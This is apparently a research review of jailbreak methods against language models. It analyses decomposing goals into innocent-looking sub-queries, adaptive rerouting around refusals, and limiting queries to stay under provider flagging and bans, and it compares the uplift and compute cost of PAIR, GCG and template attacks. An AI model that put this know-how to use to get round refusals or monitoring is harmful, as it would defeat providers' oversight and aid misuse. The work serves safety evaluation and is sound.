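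Organising a surprise party is a chain. The organiser has to find out the date of the birthday before booking a room, and book the room before sending invitations with its address. Identifying the secret city is a pool, because the attacker can ask about the coast and the trams in either order and learn something from either answer alone. Some goals, such as making the house sauce, are mixtures. Most of the ingredients are a pool, but nobody can make the sauce without the added spice.

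### A chain of six steps

Suppose a chain has six steps, the target model answers each question 80% of the time, and refusals are independent. The model will answer all six only 26% of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$), so a bare chain is as brittle as Wei and colleagues say.

But the attacker may be able to think of substitutes, meaning other questions that would do the same job. If each of $n$ steps has $m$ substitutes and each question passes with probability $p$, a step fails only when the model refuses all $m+1$ versions of it. The chance of completing the chain is

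$$\left(1-(1-p)^{m+1}\right)^{n}$$

One substitute per step raises the chance from 26% to 78%, and two raise it to 95%. The attacker doesn't need feedback for this, since a fixed list can include every substitute from the start. An attacker who reads the replies sends a substitute only after a refusal, so they get the same chance with far fewer queries.

| Plan | Queries | All six steps pass |
|---|---|---|
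| Fixed, no substitutes | 6 | 26% |
| Fixed, one substitute per step | 12 | 78% |
| Fixed, two substitutes per step | 18 | 95% |
| Adaptive, up to two substitutes per step | About 7 on average | 95% |

The saving matters most when the query budget is tight. With eight queries, an attacker following a fixed plan has two spare queries and must guess in advance which steps will need them, which gives at most a 38% chance of success. An adaptive attacker who never runs out of substitutes can use the spare queries on whichever steps are refused, and succeeds 80% of the time.

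Fixed chains are also difficult because the attacker has to write the later questions before seeing the earlier answers. This is easy if the target model keeps its own results, because the organiser can ask an office agent to "book the cheapest room on the list" without having seen the list. If the target is a chatbot and each question starts a new conversation, someone has to copy the earlier answer into the next question. The plan is still effectively fixed if that only means filling in a blank, but if the answer determines what to ask next, the attacker is doing adaptive search.

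The 80% figure may also be too pessimistic for the attacker. At DecompBench's pass rate of about 97%, a fixed chain of six steps gets through 83% of the time, so rerouting around refusals could add at most 17 percentage points.

Kothamasu and colleagues report that no DecompBench task in which an agent refused a subtask ended in full success, which supports Wei and colleagues on this point. But most of the failed tasks involved no refusal. In one run, the agent misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value to every later step, reporting success throughout. An attacker who checked each result might have caught the mistake, so in chains like these feedback may help more with finding errors than with getting around refusals.

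The same arithmetic predicts that longer chains fail more often. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of subtasks and success. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the longer tasks also differed from the shorter ones in other ways, and only one task had as few as three subtasks and only one as many as nine.

### A pool of ten answers

If the assistant refuses one of the ten yes-or-no questions that would identify the secret city, two cities remain and the attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If it refuses each question 20% of the time, the attacker gets all ten answers only 11% of the time, which is also how often a ten-step chain would succeed with the same refusal rate and no substitutes for refused steps. But the attacker can guess any missing answer, so it has a $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ chance of getting each one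 right and identifies the city 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

A fixed list can also include a spare question to make up for a refusal. Suppose ten questions ask for the ten binary digits of the city's number, and an eleventh asks whether those digits contain an even number of ones. If the assistant refuses any one of the eleven, the attacker can still work out all ten digits from the other answers. An adaptive attacker would also need an eleventh question after a refusal, so feedback saves a question only when the assistant answers all of the first ten.

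Sometimes a refusal reveals information. If the assistant declines to discuss harbours only when the chosen city has one, an attacker can infer from a refusal that the city has a harbour.

There is some evidence that real goals can behave like pools. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) split dangerous multiple-choice questions into sub-queries. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the sub-queries, yet the attack still got about half of the original questions right. If every question had been a chain of six necessary steps, that rate of refusal would have left about 1% of them answerable. However, the multiple-choice format allows lucky guesses, which a real attacker couldn't rely on.

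### How much feedback is worth without refusals

If the attacker can number the cities in binary and the assistant answers every question truthfully, ten fixed questions do as well as ten adaptive ones. In *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (2015), Variani, Lahouel and colleagues note that asking about binary digits works equally well for finding a hidden point on a line.

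This assumes that the attacker can ask any question. Suppose the assistant will say only whether the city lies north of a given latitude. Ten latitudes chosen in advance cut the map into 11 bands, which leaves about 93 cities in each band even if the attacker spaces them well. An adaptive attacker can halve the remaining cities with each of ten questions and finish with one. Feedback can therefore be very valuable even when nothing goes wrong, if the available questions are crude.

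Adapting also helps when some of the answers are wrong. Variani and colleagues studied fixed lists that repeat the question about each digit to guard against errors. With four times as many questions, such a list can settle only about twice as many digits, while an adaptive attacker who keeps halving the likely range can settle four times as many. Some of this disadvantage probably comes from asking about one digit at a time. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) cites Claude Shannon's proof that feedback doesn't raise the maximum rate at which information can pass through a noisy channel. The paper applies similar reasoning to group testing, in which a laboratory tests mixtures of samples to find a few defective ones, and finds that the same lower bound on the number of tests applies to adaptive and fixed testing.

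Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019) prove a more general result for attempts that may fail in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*. In their setting, a person can try a limited selection of items, each of which works independently with a known probability. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to a collection than it would to any part of that collection. The best fixed plan is then worth at least half as much, on average, as the best adaptive plan. Without diminishing returns, the advantage of adapting can be arbitrarily large.

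Bradac and colleagues' theorem isn't about jailbreaks, but it can be applied to them by treating an answered sub-query as an item that works. The city example meets the theorem's condition if the attacker's progress is measured in bits, because every answer adds exactly one. It fails the condition if the attacker cares only about the chance of naming the right city, which doubles with every answer. A six-step chain also fails, because the first five steps are worth nothing without the sixth. The theorem's guarantee for the fixed plan therefore applies when partial knowledge is useful, but not when the attacker needs certainty.

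### Refusals that share a cause

The substitutes in the six-step chain were so effective because each refusal was independent of the others. Real refusals often have a common cause, such as the subject, a word that appears in several questions or an account that has already attracted attention.

Suppose one step in ten concerns a subject that the assistant will never discuss, and that it refuses one question in nine on other subjects. A single question still passes 80% of the time. But with one substitute per step, the attacker's chance of completing the chain is now 49% instead of 78%, and with two it is 53% instead of 95%. More substitutes add almost nothing, because the chance that none of the six steps is on a forbidden subject is only $0.9^6$, or 53%.

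A shared cause of refusals can also make a fixed plan without substitutes less likely to fail. If the assistant judges all six steps alike, answering all of them 80% of the time and none otherwise, the plan succeeds 80% of the time. In both cases, the attacker gains less from reacting to refusals than if the refusals were independent.

Repeating a refused question word for word seems unlikely to work in most cases. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The outcome changed between attempts for only 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because they fell on the border of what the models treated as harmful. Innocent-looking sub-queries may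 be closer to that border than the openly harmful prompts that made up most of the test, so repeating them might work more often.

Rewording a refused request can help if the wording caused the refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained security jargon and 11.2% of equivalent requests without it. Another model will often refuse the same request. In *FalseReject* (2025), a study of needless refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 had refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude had.

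A refusal may also affect the model's next answer in the same conversation. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that five-turn automated attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but only 6.64% of the time when the target model's first reply was a refusal. The paper's explanation is that the refusal stays in the conversation, but the goals that drew a refusal at the start could equally have been harder all along.

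*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separated these explanations with an experiment on harmless opinion questions about types of institution. Nine models each received the same small request in several ways, including directly and after a larger version designed to make the model refuse. The results went in opposite directions.

| Target model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after the larger request |
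|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The pattern didn't hold for requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. On those requests, no model became significantly more willing after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became less willing by 13.3 percentage points. A refusal can therefore change the odds that a model answers the next question, and an attacker can't easily predict in which direction. Starting a new conversation removes the refusal from what the model reads, but not from the account's history.

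A substitute also has to serve the same purpose as the question it replaces. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. After the rewrite, 263 were no longer refused. An explanation might still be useful evidence in a pool, but it would leave the step undone in a chain that needs the instructions.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a biology request, the attacker may still get a weaker answer from Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That answer could be enough for an easy step but useless for one that requires Fable 5.

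### The price of another question

Every substitute also gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. If each query has an independent chance $f$ of being flagged, the chance that none of $k$ queries is flagged is $(1-f)^k$. When $f$ is 5%, that chance is 74% for 6 queries, 54% for 12 and 5% for 60.

This changes the comparison between the plans for the six-step chain. The fixed plan with two substitutes per step almost always completes the chain, but its 18 queries go unnoticed only 40% of the time. The adaptive plan needs about seven queries and goes unnoticed about 70% of the time. Feedback helps here because it lets the attacker skip unnecessary queries. A long adaptive search with repeated refusals would lose this advantage.

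The 5% is an invented figure, and real queries aren't all equally likely to be flagged. A refused question is probably more likely to be flagged than an answered one, so the attackers who need the most substitutes are also the most likely to be noticed. A monitor that reads the whole history may also be more likely to flag each further related question, in which case the formula understates the risk of asking many.

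A flag can then make later refusals more likely. OpenAI says in its guidance on GPT-5.6 that many risky biology or cybersecurity requests can lead to extra checks on all of an account's requests, including those about other subjects. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity can extend them. They can also apply across both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, so switching products may not avoid them.

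Persistent attackers can lose access altogether. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests to GPT-5 first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model if it continues, usually after seven days. If the organisation has given each of its customers an identifier, OpenAI can block one customer instead, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. Losing access in the middle of a chain blocks the remaining steps and all their substitutes. In a pool, the attacker keeps whatever the earlier answers revealed.

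Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System trust reporting*. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how often someone asking innocent-looking sub-queries gets caught. Wider enforcement also affects honest users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company's safeguards sometimes flag legitimate security work.

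### What a refusal costs prompt optimisation

In prompt optimisation, a refusal uses up only one attempt, and the attacker needs just one prompt to work. A bare chain fails if any step fails. Suppose a model refuses 80% of disguised prompts, independently of one another. At least one of six will succeed 74% of the time ($1-0.8^6$). The six-step chain succeeded only 26% of the time, even though the model refused just 20% of its questions.

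Attempts are probably not independent here either, since a model may resist some goals much more than others. Suppose the average chance of success is 10% per attempt. If every goal had that same chance, ten attempts at each would achieve about 65% of them. If half the goals had a 20% chance and the rest had none, ten attempts at each would achieve only about 45%, and further attempts could never raise that above 50%.

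*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at jailbreaks and at ordinary problems. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Averaged over many problems, success improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems have an extremely low chance of success on each attempt. A refusal is therefore a small setback when the goal is easy, but if a hard goal has already been refused fifty times, the next fifty attempts may fail too.

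Each failed prompt contains the whole request, so the provider may learn far more about the attacker's goal from the record of a failed search than from a refused question about trams.

### An experiment with planned refusals

To measure how much a refusal matters, researchers would have to choose in advance which steps the target model refuses. Otherwise, refusals will tend to occur more often on harder goals, and researchers can't tell whether the refusal or the difficulty of the goal caused the failure.

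The goals could be harmless secrets like the city, half built as chains and half as pools. The researchers would run each goal with no steps blocked, with one random step blocked, and with every question on one subject blocked. The last condition would show what happens when substitutes fail together. Based on Jordan's experiment, they could also have the target model refuse an unrelated question, to separate the effect of losing a needed answer from the effect of having just refused something.

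Four attackers would attempt every goal with the same query budget, helper model and judge:

- a fixed list with no substitutes
- a fixed list that uses the rest of the budget on substitutes
- an attacker who sends a prepared substitute after each refusal but ignores what the answers say
- a full adaptive search

If Wei and colleagues are right about refusals, the second attacker should do as well as the fourth when no step is blocked, and worse when one is. If the third attacker matches the fourth when a step is blocked, the benefit comes from noticing refusals, and a simple program could provide it. If the fourth does much better even when no step is blocked, its advantage comes from what it learns from the answers.

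## How much the attacker must already know

An attacker can get around a refused question only by thinking of another that serves the same purpose, and that takes knowledge. Three kinds matter: knowledge of the subject, such as geography in the city example; knowledge of jailbreak technique, or how to word or arrange requests so that a model answers them; and knowledge of the target model's internals, such as its weights.

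| Method | Subject | Technique | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Little | Little, given published software | Weights of the target or a similar model |
| PAIR, TAP | Little, except to check the answer | Much, but the attacking model supplies it | None |
| Static decomposition | Enough to plan every question and combine the answers | Some, to keep the questions innocent-looking | None |
| Adaptive search | Enough to follow the answers and combine them | Some, to keep the questions innocent-looking | None |

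Some evidence suggests that jailbreaking technique is separate from scientific knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues compared attacking models' exam scores with the models' success at jailbreaking. Success correlated most strongly with scores in social-science subjects, including psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. This is only a hint, because better models score higher on almost everything. Also, all four attacks in the study tried to get the target model to give the harmful answer itself, and an attacker who has to plan sub-queries may need more scientific knowledge.

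Even in prompt optimisation, subject knowledge helps an attacker choose among the replies. Panfilov and colleagues let each attack make up to 25 attempts per goal and tried different judges inside PAIR. A better judge hardly changed the chance that at least one attempt succeeded, but it was better at identifying which attempt had succeeded. Researchers can check every reply afterwards, while an attacker who doesn't know the subject has to trust one of them and may pick a wrong answer.

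Tests with human attackers tend to recruit people who are already skilled at jailbreaking. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and most said they had jailbreaking experience. Their results are a poor guide to what a biologist who had never tried a jailbreak could do. Technique matters, since combinations of tricks chosen by experts beat random combinations on every model that Timm and colleagues tested. But it is easy to share, because one person can write software or a template that thousands can use.

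### The expertise paradox

Wei and colleagues claim that an attacker who knows how to split the task into good questions could manage without the target model, while one without that expertise will plan the wrong questions. They call this a paradox. In both cases, the attack achieves little that the attacker couldn't have achieved anyway.

The usual reply is that knowing what to ask is easier than knowing the answers, as with the doctor's questionnaire, but it still takes some knowledge. Suppose an auction house's assistant must not say whether a violin is genuine, but will answer ordinary questions about it. A visitor who knows nothing about violins might ask only about the label, which a forger can copy, and not think to ask about the wood.

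In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on harmless questions. Their example is "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" Splitting this into two questions about ages takes only reading comprehension, but answering them takes factual knowledge. They trained a small model, Vicuna-13B, to copy either how GPT-3.5 split questions or how it answered them.

| Who splits | Who answers | School maths | Questions about a passage |
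|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 |

After training, the small model split questions about as well as its teacher but was still much worse at answering them. Wu and colleagues also found that choosing each question after reading the previous answer did not help on these tasks, because the questions seldom depended on one another.

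These results support the reply, but the set-up was easier than a real attack. The answering model was given the original question along with the sub-questions, so it could make up for a bad split. In static decomposition, the target model never receives the whole goal, so it can't point out a missing sub-question, such as the one about the wood.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) offers some support for the paradox. It reports that language models could solve nearly all the problems in the same school maths test once they had a correct split, and that breaking such a problem into steps one can solve is essentially solving it. It also found that skill at splitting doesn't carry over well between subjects. Examples of how to split maths problems didn't help models split questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The paradox is therefore probably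 strongest for goals that resemble a proof or a design, where the main difficulty is finding the steps, and weaker for goals that mainly require collecting facts.

A good split also depends on which model will answer. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of models that write short programs together. One model, the splitter, proposes the next intermediate result, and the other writes code to produce it. In one task, the program had to turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4 by subtracting 2 from each number, dropping everything that wasn't positive and doubling the rest. The correct first result is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A splitter trained only to imitate reference solutions proposed 7, 0, 2, 3, −1, which is right in three of five places but useless, because no single operation can turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

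Zenkner and colleagues trained a second splitter with feedback on what the code-writing model could do easily. Its steps matched the reference steps less often, yet they led to more correct programs on two kinds of list problem. With these steps, the code-writing model even solved some tasks that it failed when given the reference steps. An expert's plan may therefore be a poor plan for a particular target model. This seems to favour adaptive search, which learns during the attack what the model can answer, although an attacker could also learn this by practising on harmless questions before writing a fixed list, much as the splitter learned it in training.

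DecompBench is evidence that an attacker can leave all the planning to a model, since Kothamasu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the harmful task and information about the office systems involved. However, the researchers wrote GPT-4o's instructions for splitting tasks specially for the benchmark, which takes skill, and a real attacker might not know what systems an organisation uses. The tasks were also office work, which a general-purpose model understands better than most specialist sciences.

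### Questions too hard for the attacker's own model

To test the paradox properly, researchers need goals that the attacker can't achieve alone. Brown and colleagues built a set called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD, for this purpose. In symbols, the misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attack completes accurately and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model already completes 80% of the tasks, no attack can show an uplift of more than 20 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that most weak models did pass 80% on the relevant parts of one popular benchmark. Another had the opposite fault, in that two safety-trained Claude models answered over 99.9% of its questions, so there were no refusals for an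 attack to overcome.

For BSD, GPT-4.1 rewrote existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous. Brown and colleagues kept a question only if it passed three filters:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer all chose the same option.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused the question.
- Two weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five.

About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The option the strong models agreed on counts as correct, so a mistake they all shared would end up in the answer key. A set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because the target models refused fewer of them.

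Each attack could make up to 12 calls to the target model per question. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the prompts for PAIR. In the decomposition attack, it wrote the sub-queries, read the target's answers and then chose an option. The last column of the table shows results for a version that used more sub-queries and a splitter with extra training. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

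| Target model | Asked directly | PAIR | Crescendo | Decomposition | Trained decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 62.7 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
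| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Decomposition did far better than PAIR on GPT-5 but worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell behind there because splitting a question reduces accuracy. When PAIR works, a strong model sees the whole question and chooses the answer, whereas in the decomposition attack a weak model has to choose from fragments. Brown and colleagues confirmed the loss of accuracy on questions that the target model was willing to answer, where splitting did worse than asking directly.

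Splitting a question is worth the loss in accuracy only if the target model would otherwise refuse. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of questions right when it answers, and splitting gets 60% right. A jailbreak then does better if it gets an answer more than two thirds of the time. Gemini answered most of the questions without any attack, so PAIR had few refusals to overcome. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and usually also resisted PAIR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly when asked directly, but PAIR still reached 62.7%, which shows that the value of splitting depends on how well the model resists the jailbreak.

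### Guessing, answer options and a small sample

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but a refusal scores zero. PAIR's 13.3% on GPT-5 is therefore worse than guessing. The decomposition attack avoided this problem because its weak model could choose an option even if GPT-5 refused every sub-query.

A real attacker whose jailbreak failed could also guess. If all of PAIR's failures on GPT-5 were refusals, guessing after each one would raise its score to about 35% ($13.3 + 0.25 \times 86.7$). The strongest jailbreak in the comparison scored 18.7% on GPT-5 and could reach 39% in the same way. These are upper limits, because some failures may have been wrong answers rather than refusals, so decomposition's lead over the best jailbreak could be as small as six percentage points, or about three questions out of 50.

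The small sample also affects other comparisons. PAIR beat decomposition on Gemini by about four questions, and the trained decomposer beat the ordinary one on GPT-5 by fewer than three. PAIR also used a weak model to write its prompts, and its limit of 12 calls gave it only one chance to revise them. A stronger attacking model or a larger budget might have narrowed the gap on GPT-5.

For the expertise paradox, the most serious problem is that the weak model saw the four options before it wrote its sub-queries. Anyone who has to say which of four named bridges is the longest can ask for the length of each, but without the list they would first have to know which bridges to consider. The options therefore supply some of the expertise that Wei and colleagues say a novice lacks, so BSD probably makes planning look easier than it is.

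The trained decomposer is better evidence for the reply. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 700 examples of how another model, o3-mini, split harmless general-knowledge questions. With o3 as the target, the score rose from 52.0% to 68.8%, although some of that gain may have come from the extra sub-queries. To check that the training hadn't just taught the decomposer more biology, they replaced the target with ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Scores stayed between about 28% and 33% with or without the training, which suggests that an attacker can learn to ask better questions about a dangerous subject without learning the subject itself.

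The same control gives a stricter measure of uplift. Decomposition without a strong model scored up to 33.2%, a little better than guessing. Compared with that score, GPT-5's help added about 12 points with the ordinary decomposer and 17 with the trained one.

### When the attacker's own model is stronger

Brown and colleagues repeated the decomposition attack with four much larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, using six sub-queries per question.

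| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | About 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Success with GPT-5 was much higher than the small model's 45.3%, but the uplift was often smaller, and for Qwen3 235B it was zero. Qwen3 235B may have had an advantage because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. Llama and Kimi scored lower on their own partly because they refused some questions. An attacker could remove those refusals by retraining the models, so their uplift in the table is probably too high.

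This half of the paradox holds for machines as well as people, because a model capable enough to use the answers well may not need them. Uplift figures therefore go out of date. A guarded model that gives attackers a large uplift today will give less once a free model can do the same work, even if nobody improves its safeguards. Brown and colleagues point out that some uplift could remain even if the attacker had a copy of the guarded model, because the provider may run it a hundred times faster or connect it to tools and private data.

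### Does adaptive search supply the missing knowledge?

Wei and colleagues say that adaptive search avoids the paradox because the attacker can learn from the target model what to ask next. In their tests, static decomposition fully succeeded on 76–82% of goals and adaptive search on 95–99%. Because both methods used the same attacking model, Wei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what the adaptive attacker learned from the target.

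In one comparison, the attacker's own model achieved 98 of 126 goals alone and 122 with the target model's help. The success rate with help was 97%, but the help added only 19 percentage points. Static decomposition achieved about 100 of the same goals against the same target, hardly more than the attacker's model achieved alone. This fits Wei and colleagues' claim that a fixed plan mostly reuses what the attacker already knows. However, these goals were a poor test of whether a fixed plan can do more, because the attacker's model could achieve all but 28 of them alone.

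The 26 goals that only the full attack achieved are better evidence that the target contributed something. But the adaptive attack had advantages besides new knowledge. It could work around a refused question, follow several lines of questioning, and try again when a judge rejected its final answer. Wei and colleagues report that it often succeeded on the first pass, so retries can't explain the whole gap. To measure how much they explain, the researchers would need to let the attacker's model retry without the target, with the same judge deciding when it stops. They would also need to give the static attack spare questions, to distinguish the effect of refusals from the effect of missing knowledge.

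### What novices manage with a model's help

In all these experiments, a language model stands in for the attacker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. The differences could matter a great deal, because a small model is trained on a little of everything and can keep trying indefinitely, while a person can search the web, ask a friend or notice that an answer makes no sense.

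Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices. Some had only internet access, and others also had several leading models from 2025. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

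The study shows that people can gain a lot from a model in a subject they barely know, which counts against the strong form of the paradox. But the models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Lack of trust may have been part of the problem, since the novices sometimes did worse by not relying on a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure includes participants who never mentioned safeguards, and many of the questions may not have triggered a refusal. The study therefore can't show which kind of jailbreak a novice would manage, or whether they would need one.

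*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory in which access to models did not help novices complete the main series of tasks. Participants who used the models more did no better. The paper suggests that using the models well may take more prompting skill than the novices gained from four hours of training. Another possibility is that struggling participants asked the models for more help, which would hide any benefit.

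### Attackers of different skill

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that each method of testing for misuse involves its own assumptions about the attacker, and recommends that evaluators state them. To examine the expertise paradox, evaluators would have to vary the attacker deliberately.

A suitable experiment could use a harmless specialist subject, such as dating old violins. The researchers would tell the target model to refuse certain questions about particular instruments but answer ordinary ones. They would recruit novices, amateur players and professional restorers, and give everyone the same weak model. They would keep only the questions that a participant had failed to answer with the weak model's help after several tries. Each participant would then use prompt optimisation, a fixed list or adaptive search, with the same number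 of calls to the target. Answers would be free text, so that nobody could guess from a list of options.

If Wei and colleagues are right, a fixed list should help the novices very little, because they won't know what to ask. The restorers would have few questions left, because they could answer most of them unaided. The amateurs might gain the most. Adaptive search should help the novices much more than a fixed list does, even when the target model refuses nothing. If planning is as easy as the reply suggests, novices should do nearly as well with a list they wrote themselves.

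Some of the novices could also work from a list written by a restorer. If they did much better than novices who wrote their own, planning was the obstacle. If they still failed, they probably couldn't combine the answers, and adaptive search might not help them either.

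## What each family costs and how good the answers are

Most comparisons of jailbreaks allow every attack the same number of queries, even though some attacks need much more computation per query than others. In a template attack, ten queries are ten messages to the target model. PAIR also runs a second model to write each message. GCG runs the target model on a batch of altered suffixes in every round, yet a test may count the round as one query. Success rates also tend to leave out whether the answers are right, and an attack that needs little computation is of little use to an attacker if most of its answers are wrong.

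### Counting computation instead of queries

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion to produce a 250-token reply. One step of each attack then costs

$$\begin{aligned} c_{\text{template}} &= 2N_M L_{\text{reply}} + 2N_J L_J \\ c_{\text{PAIR}} &= c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A \\ c_{\text{GCG}} &= c_{\text{template}} + 131 \times 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} \end{aligned}$$

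where $M$ is the target model, $J$ is the judge, $A$ is PAIR's attacking model and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request and suffix together. The 131 covers 128 altered suffixes and an allowance of three runs for calculating the gradient. If the request and suffix come to 30 tokens, GCG's extra term adds about 63 trillion operations per step on an 8-billion-parameter model, roughly 16 times the cost of the reply itself.

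A risk-compute curve plots the share of goals achieved against the average computation used per goal. Suppose an attack uses 10 trillion operations per step and is tried on four goals. It achieves one goal on the first step, another on the second, and never achieves the other two. With a limit of one step per goal, it uses 10 trillion operations per goal and achieves 25% of the goals. With a limit of two, it takes seven steps in total, because it stops early on the goal it achieves on the first step. It then uses an average of 17.5 trillion operations per goal and achieves 50% of the goals, so its compute to 50% risk is 17.5 trillion operations.

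The table gives this measure in trillions of operations for 200 harmful goals, with a limit of ten steps. Tulu 3 is a useful test case because its developers released a version after each stage of training.

| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained only to predict text | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After training on example replies | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
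| After training on preferences (Tulu3-8B-DPO) | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Against Tulu3-8B-DPO, templates reached the halfway mark with the least computation, about 41 trillion operations, compared with 80 trillion for PAIR and 521 trillion for GCG. PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps, achieving 75% of the goals, compared with 67% for templates and 52% for GCG. GCG might have achieved more with a longer run, since it normally takes hundreds of steps.

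Even GCG needed little compute. A ten-step run over all 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or at most three minutes per goal. Templates and PAIR took an hour or less, or under 20 seconds per goal. However, the target models were small, and larger ones need more compute per token.

Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after its first stage of safety-relevant training. The later stages reduced the computation needed to attack it, and by the end templates needed only half as much as after the first stage. Developers normally release the final version, which may be easier to attack than an earlier version they already have.

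### Larger models, borrowed suffixes and uneven protection

GCG's cost rose twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, while the cost of template attacks rose less than threefold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size protects it well against GCG but poorly against templates.

Much of that contrast comes from how the operations are counted. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes far more compute even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. The increase is less visible for templates because the judge uses most of the compute. A 250-token reply from the 0.5B model takes only about 0.25 trillion operations, so the judge, which has 8 billion parameters, must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. An attacker who read the replies themselves wouldn't need that compute. The success rates are better evidence of a real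 difference in resistance. Over the same range of sizes, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

A transfer attack avoids some of GCG's computation, because the attacker can work out the suffix on a small open model. But Ehghaghi and colleagues measured its success rate at 15% on one set of goals and 6% on a second. The amount of computation saved is hard to calculate because the paper names two source models, one 16 times as large as the other.

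The computation an attack needs also varies by subject, which averages don't show. On a Qwen3 model with extra safety training, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime. The extra training had even made cybercrime slightly easier to exploit per unit of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

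### The price of a universal jailbreak

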